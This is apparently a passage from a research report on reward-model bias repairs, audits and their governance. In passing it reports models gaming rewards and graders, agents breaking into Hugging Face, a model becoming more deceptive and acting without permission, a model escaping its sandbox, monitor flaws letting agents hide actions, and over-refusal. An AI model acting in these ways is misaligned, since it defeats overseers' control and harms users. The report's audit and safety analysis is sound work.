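The reward model, the repair and the audit responses are identical in every row, so every audit score is too. (The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 where the second and third rows have −0.5, so confidence falls there instead of rising. The argument works either way.)

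The theorem shows that audits can fail but doesn't establish how often they do. It also assumes that the audit responses don't come from the starting model. If a developer samples them from the starting model and knows $\beta$, weighting each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ estimates what the trained policy will do. This works when optimisation is mild. With 10,000 samples and the repaired reward from the two-feature example, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 3,700 ordinary samples at $\beta = 1$, and one from 180 at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.25$, a handful of responses get nearly all the weight and the estimate is useless.

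Ranking accuracy also doesn't detect changes in the scale of the scores. If a repair halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but the policy trains as if $\beta$ had doubled. In the two-feature example, the repair instead increases the standard deviation of the scores from 0.89 to 1.00. Rescaling the repaired reward to the original spread would still leave a confidence shift of $0.89/\beta$, so the change of scale explains only a small part of the increase in confidence.

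### What a developer has to measure

A second theorem states that developers can always identify the outcome of a repair if they know the average true quality and the average of every unwanted feature under both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it specifies what to measure. It also applies to methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model, because the condition depends only on the two policies.

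The theorem assumes that scores and features stay within bounds on the starting model's responses, that no feature duplicates a combination of the others, and that each can vary while the others stay fixed. The last assumption is only roughly true of text. For example, a five-word response can't contain 40 exclamation marks. The larger obstacle is that the developer needs a complete list of unwanted features and a measure of true quality, and nobody has either.

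Real measurements are also noisy, so the researchers count a change only if it exceeds the sampling error. They don't correct for testing many features, because they would rather raise false alarms than miss a substitution.

The choice of audit data can determine whether a repair raises or lowers quality. Lamparth and colleagues simulate a reward that depends on both length and length squared, then estimate its length weight on two audit sets. The estimate is +1.0 on responses of typical length and −1.4 on unusually short ones. With the same reward model and starting policy, subtracting the first estimate lowers true quality by 0.10, while subtracting the second increases the reward for length and, in this simulation, raises true quality by 0.14.

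### A length penalty in real training

The researchers then tested for substitution in actual training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran each setting four times with different random seeds. They tested the trained models on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and general knowledge questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, the model had to write an answer and state the probability that it was right.

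| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers that become wrong when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

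At the highest penalty setting, the policy got many more general-knowledge questions wrong while becoming slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty is responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both changes and called the penalty a success. The results at 4 points are mostly too close to the margin of error to interpret, and sycophancy did not change significantly at either setting.

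The experiment is better evidence of hidden damage than of a shift towards confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty removes hedging and that reward models penalise hedged answers, which would explain the extra confidence. They didn't test whether the reward for confidence had become more influential, or whether the policies refused more questions. The accuracy figure of 0.41 is also uncertain (95% interval 0.29 to 0.52).

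The policies also did not come close to the optimum that the theorems describe. Training used $\beta = 0.02$. At the optimum for that value, the largest penalty would make a response 55 times as likely for every token it saved, other things being equal, but the average response became only 34 tokens shorter.

Other length penalties may push a policy toward a different fault. A 2025 study by Yuchun Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to three other models. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence. The study gave examples of the refusals but did not measure whether the penalty had made them more common.

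Penalising length could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues used existing data to examine 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be at fault in a conflict. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the post, so a length penalty could favour them. However, when the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, siding with the person had no reliable link to the length of the response.

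### Re-testing two published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two existing repairs for length bias on five reward models. One, a calibration method from 2025, fits a smooth curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it. The other is the linear probe from Fein and colleagues. A small Llama model generated 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the highest-scoring one before and after each repair.

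With all prompts pooled, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score across the five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives these within-prompt correlations for 512 general requests. The length-adjusted win rates compare the responses chosen after each repair with those chosen before it, so 50% means no change.

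| Reward model | Correlation: original | With calibration | With probe | Win rate: calibration | Win rate: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
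| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The calibration reversed the bias in all three Skywork models, which then favoured short responses. The probe reduced the correlation every time and improved the chosen responses for four of the five reward models.

But even the within-prompt correlation was a poor guide to quality, so developers have to compare the responses themselves to know whether they improved. The probe almost eliminated the correlation for the second reward model, yet produced the worst win rate in the table. The calibration more than doubled the size of the correlation for the last reward model, and the responses got slightly better.

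Most of these differences in quality are small. On 807 school mathematics problems, the largest loss was 3.6 percentage points, for the second reward model with the calibration, and the largest gain was also 3.6 points, for the oldest reward model with the probe. The researchers used the same standard calibration setting for every reward model. Length was the only unwanted feature they measured, so they can't tell whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection. Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer also helped develop the probe, so its better results need confirmation from another group.

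### A survey of 30 repairs

None of the 30 published works on repairs that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to certify a success. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the re-tests above. Another 12 tested the resulting policies and reported an improvement, but did not track a stated list of other unwanted features. The other 13 did not measure the repair's effect on the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's responses, although it is one of the features a length repair seems most likely to change.

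These counts show that evidence is missing, which doesn't mean that 30 repairs failed. The researchers set their own standard, and it is demanding. A developer might reasonably accept a repair with a small side effect if the responses clearly improved, and those 12 works may include many such cases.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct several biases together by finding neurons whose activity correlates strongly with a predefined list of biases and suppressing those neurons' signals. They note that existing methods of this kind usually target length alone, which leads to trade-offs in performance. In the two-feature example, removing both weights would leave length and confidence at their starting levels. But a policy can still exploit a feature that isn't on the list, so a repair to several biases needs the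 same checks as a repair to one.

### A checking procedure

The recommendations in *Reward Bias Substitution* can be arranged as a procedure:

1. Before testing, list the unwanted features to track. Length, confidence and sycophancy are the minimum, and formatting, hedging and any biases from an automated search are sensible additions. Choose a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's biases.
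2. Use the original and repaired rewards on the same starting policy and prompts, either in best-of-N sampling or in short training runs with several seeds.
3. Compare quality and every listed feature between the two sets of responses, with margins of error, and find the outcome in the table of five.
4. Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the repair. If it has changed, repeat the comparison with the repaired scores rescaled to match.
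5. If quality hasn't improved, try the repair at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its strength. An improvement at some lower strength means that the full repair was too strong. If no strength helps, the repair has probably removed something useful.
6. Repeat the test with a second starting policy from a different family of models. If the repair was fitted to data, fit it again on data from another source, such as human instead of machine labels.

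Best-of-N is a good first test because the original and repaired rewards can choose from the same samples. In the two-feature example, best-of-16 with the original reward would pick responses averaging 0.79 standard deviations above the starting mean in both length and confidence. With the repaired reward, the picks would average 1.06 standard deviations below the starting mean in length and 1.77 above it in confidence, so the substitution that the regression missed would be obvious. For 500 prompts, the policy has to write 8,000 responses. At the earlier price of half a cent per verdict, each quality comparison by a judge model across those prompts costs at most about $2.50.

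Training runs are still necessary before a large or risky deployment, because reinforcement learning can amplify rare responses far more than best-of-16 can. Four seeds may also be too few, since the interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide.

### What the procedure can miss

A good result covers only the features developers measured, so Lamparth and colleagues suggest that developers claim "no substitution within the measured panel" rather than "no substitution". Averages can also hide changes. If a policy became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones, its average confidence could stay the same.

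Whether a repair appears to have worked can depend on the quality measure. The researchers classified the strongest length penalty as harmful substitution because TriviaQA accuracy fell. If they had used MMLU accuracy, which hardly changed, they would have classified it as neutral substitution. A developer who used MMLU and didn't measure confidence would have concluded that the penalty only shortened responses. Neither test measures tone or usefulness, so a chatbot developer would also need human comparisons.

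A further problem is that the procedure will tend to miss some substitutions when a feature is partly useful. For example, longer responses are sometimes better because they contain more information. In those cases, length counts as relevant to quality under the definitions, so a shift towards it doesn't count as substitution.

The training evidence comes from one policy with 3 billion parameters, one reward model and one set of training prompts. No one appears to have independently replicated the result yet, but the code is public. A useful replication would train a larger policy and test the proposed explanation directly by measuring how much the reward model's score rises with stated confidence among equally long responses to the same prompt.

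## Who runs such audits today, and who can require them?

Anyone can audit an open-weight reward model, and several groups of researchers have examined Skywork's. The reward models and graders behind commercial chatbots are private, so their developers decide what to check, when, and how much to publish. Governments have some influence over these decisions, but the main laws on advanced AI mostly concern severe risks from finished models and set few specific requirements for the rewards used in training.

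### What developers disclose

OpenAI has published data on the reward that favoured goblins, the rubrics extracted from two of its reward models, and the graders that accidentally received private reasoning, all described above. Each account covers a particular fault or a few scorers. They show that the company can audit its rewards in detail, but not how often it does so or what it does with most of the findings.

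After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, for its most capable models, the company is improving its reward models to "better detect and discourage unsafe behavior" and training the models to exploit weaknesses in rewards and graders less often. The post includes no measurements of either change, so readers can't tell how much the reward models have improved. The aim is also narrower than a search for unnamed biases, since a reward model could penalise every attempted break-in and still favour invented quotations.

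OpenAI has been more specific about monitoring, which must now cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, staff track how often training responses are flagged for misalignment and use the trend to decide whether to continue or modify a run. This can reveal a reward that encourages misconduct, but a rise in goblins would probably not be flagged.

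Checks on finished models have also stopped a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. The decision kept a flawed model from users, but OpenAI had already paid to train it. The reported explanation describes what the model did wrong but doesn't identify a cause in its rewards, which the company would need to know before training the base model again.

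Anthropic has disclosed a similar pause. According to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, it stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk environments for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier to monitor those environments, designed so that training would not encourage the model to evade it. Most of the training has resumed.

Anthropic has previously disclosed the share of training episodes that exposed private reasoning to the reward function, and how often a monitor detected that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader. These are useful measurements of what happened during training, but outsiders can't tell from them which tests an Anthropic reward model has to pass before training begins.

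Some developers also use training environments made by other companies. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026), the founders of a Chinese AI safety community propose placing staff inside Chinese AI companies to find and fix faulty environments from domestic data vendors. They write that two-thirds of the environments released with Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 had leaks in their Git logs, the records of past changes to a program's code. If a log contains the fix for a bug, a policy can copy the fix instead of working it out.

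The post gives no method or sample size for that figure, and its authors are looking for partners and funding, but their explanation for the neglect is plausible. They estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction, and say employees told them that project leads prefer to assign senior researchers to improving capabilities. A fault at a vendor could affect several developers at once, so one audit of the vendor might be cheaper than separate audits by every customer.

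### What a training safety case would require

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the origins of safety cases in safety-critical industries and calls the debate about applying them to frontier AI "nascent". It defines a safety case as an argument about deployment, while AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a broader definition that also covers training.

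A safety case written just before release comes too late to prevent a faulty reward from shaping the policy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

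Several of the recommendations concern rewards. Besides reviewing their datasets, developers would tune graders to penalise models that exploit the environment and would prevent graders from seeing the model's reasoning, The Indian Express reports. They would also analyse earlier runs, according to Zvi's outline of the guidelines. Such an analysis might have shown OpenAI, before it reused the Nerdy reward, that the reward favoured goblins.

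*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes another safeguard. If a model turns out to be misaligned, developers should be able to identify every later use of it, including any data it generated and any responses it graded. They need to trace the grading too, because a search for reused responses would miss cases where a faulty model had graded another model's work.

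These measures would produce evidence that a developer had looked for faults, but they don't set a limit on how many faults are acceptable. If a dataset review found that one task in ten had a broken test, the developer would still have to decide whether to start the training run.

Under the guidelines, several senior people would make that decision, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the run. The research head has an interest in continuing, but this does less damage when the other two can each stop the run. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to take the work seriously but could also discourage them from recording bad news.

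A commenter quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the related objection that asking people to argue for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. A team that wants to start training can highlight the audits its reward model passed and say little about those it failed. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by including dissents and pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why.

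In the same discussion, the researcher Joshua Clymer expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking. He gives the example of faults that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. Suppose a reward model encourages a dangerous response that a policy produces once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of including the response, while a million conversations with users would include about ten. Anyone writing a safety case has to explain why a clean test result is reassuring despite the possibility of such faults. In this example, the result wouldn't be reassuring because the test is too small.

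By November 2026, OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process. Its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These checks are internal, so outsiders can assess the arguments about rewards only if the company shows them the documents.

### How far outside auditors can reach

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an outside audit can justify. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to private information. Such audits are broader than the audits of training components described so far, and the levels apply to companies and their systems. The last column below is an inference about what each level would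 mean for a reward model.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 | Likely reach into rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline | Whatever the developer chooses to show |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Probably the first level with regular access to reward models and training records |
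| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and coverage of all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible | Independent tests of the rewards |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible | Proof that the audited reward model is the one used in training |

The difference between the last two levels matters if a developer is dishonest, because the developer could give auditors a clean reward model and train the policy on another. To rule this out, auditors would need records from the training run that the developer couldn't alter, and a way to match those records to the reward model they had tested.

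Brundage and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about a whole system or company from a single component. For example, an outside auditor who tested one of the reward signals behind OpenAI's GPT-4o update, without the weights that combined them, could have reached the wrong conclusion. The researchers recommend that audit findings expire automatically when their assumptions stop being true. A developer would then need a new audit whenever it retrained a reward model or changed the weights.

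For three weeks in July and August 2026, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine a related safeguard at OpenAI, the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers did not verify this.

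Two outside reviewers found serious faults in a private system within weeks, which is encouraging for audits of rewards. The publication terms were much weaker. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

Reviewers can also examine a company's evidence without working inside the company. Redwood Research did this for OpenAI's account of the graders that saw private reasoning, and has offered to review similar documents from other companies. This kind of review takes much less time, but the reviewers depend on what the company chooses to measure and share.

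In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's first agreements in November:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access related to training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions |
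| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, responses from the run and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations done after training | Models, evaluation results and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training runs | Analysis of model internals |

OpenAI's general list of resources for assessors doesn't include reward models or graders, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access according to "what each evaluation needs". Apollo has a strong reason to ask for the reward signals, because one of the claims it will assess is that training did not encourage subversion. With checkpoints alone, it could learn whether subversion became more common, but to find the cause, it would also need to score subversive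 and honest versions of the same transcript with each reward signal.

The terms for publishing Apollo's results improve on those of the summer pilot. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports, one of them on training incentives. OpenAI may remove confidential information but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. If a finding rests on a conversation with an employee, either OpenAI must formally confirm it or Apollo must establish it another way.

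Critics say the arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Zvi points out that the four assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, that the company limits whom they can talk to, and that none of them will check whether it keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. METR's assessment is also narrower than the one it had proposed. These objections apply to audits of rewards, because a Slack conversation may be the only record of why someone kept a reward signal despite a warning. Still, the agreements give outsiders access to evidence from training that they couldn't get by testing the finished chatbot.

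### What the law requires

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI applies the framework's risk processes to covered models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. A reward model that only scores responses during training doesn't naturally fit either group. Its faults would usually matter under the framework only if they affected a covered model and contributed to a catastrophic or systemic risk.

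California's law sets a high bar, defining catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A reward that taught a model to hide break-ins might be relevant, but one that favored padding or invented quotations almost certainly would not be, even if it made millions of answers worse.

The EU AI Act comes closer to addressing rewards. Its Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. A regulator could reasonably interpret the last item as covering rewards, since reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise them. But a company could accurately document that it trained a model on human preferences and rubric scores without having checked either for biases.

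Courts might go further and force a company to accept outside checks. Zvi reports that Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to stop the development of ChatGPT until it has guardrails approved by a third party. Some commentators doubt that the request can survive a free-speech challenge. California also sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. But a court order would come after harm had allegedly occurred, and judges are poorly placed to choose tests for a reward model.

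For now, voluntary commitments cover more of the training process than these laws do. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could publish a common method for auditing rewards, which regulators could later adopt.

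### Should governments make these checks mandatory?

The simplest argument for requiring audits is that they can catch faults early. The search described earlier costs roughly $1,000 in language model calls, far less than training a leading model that its developer then has to withhold. Developers may still skip audits that aren't required, because some of the harm from a fault falls on users, who receive flattering or invented answers. A company racing its competitors may also care more than its users do about releasing a model a few weeks sooner.

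Competition strengthens this argument. CMLKevin and Sun report that Chinese AI companies widely see slowing development as too costly. If only one company pauses to repair its rewards, its rivals have time to get ahead. A requirement for every developer would remove much of that disadvantage, at least within one country. Zvi adds that companies following a law would avoid the antitrust problems that could arise if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

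A mandate could also make results comparable, although this is difficult because reward models can score on different scales. Suppose two companies each report that flattery adds one point to a response's score. If the scores on typical responses have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first company and 5 for the second, the first reward model favors flattery much more strongly. Dividing by the standard deviation would help, but the effect on the policy also depends on $\beta$ and on how often the starting model flatters users. A useful standard would therefore require companies to report all three figures, measured on the same prompts.

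A serious objection is that a full audit could reveal company secrets, including what a company pays annotators to prefer and how it combines its reward signals. AI companies already worry that embedded evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. In the summer pilot, researchers from METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. The same arrangement would work for a reward model that an auditor only needs to query. The company could keep its rubrics confidential while the auditor published the number of serious biases and what the company did about each one.

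Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Reward models are particularly at risk, because a legislature would find it easiest to require a fixed list of tests, and developers could tune their reward models to pass them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. In one of the company's evaluations, a model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to post results on a public website, which its earlier, less persistent models had not managed. A law would therefore have to let auditors add tests as they found new faults.

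The methods are also immature. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common, because qualitative arguments still dominate the subject. Regulators would therefore struggle to defend a pass mark, especially since audit scores alone can't always show whether a repair worked.

These objections are much stronger against requiring a passing score than against requiring developers to audit and report. Even without agreement on what score is safe, a rule could require developers to search each reward model used to train a major release for biases, record every bias they confirm, and name the person who accepted or repaired it.

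A reporting duty would still reward companies that search badly, since they would have less to report. Auditors could counter this by planting biases in a copy of the reward model and publishing how many the company's search finds. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted biases, a short list of real ones is fairly reassuring. If it finds only four, the company has probably missed most of the real ones too.
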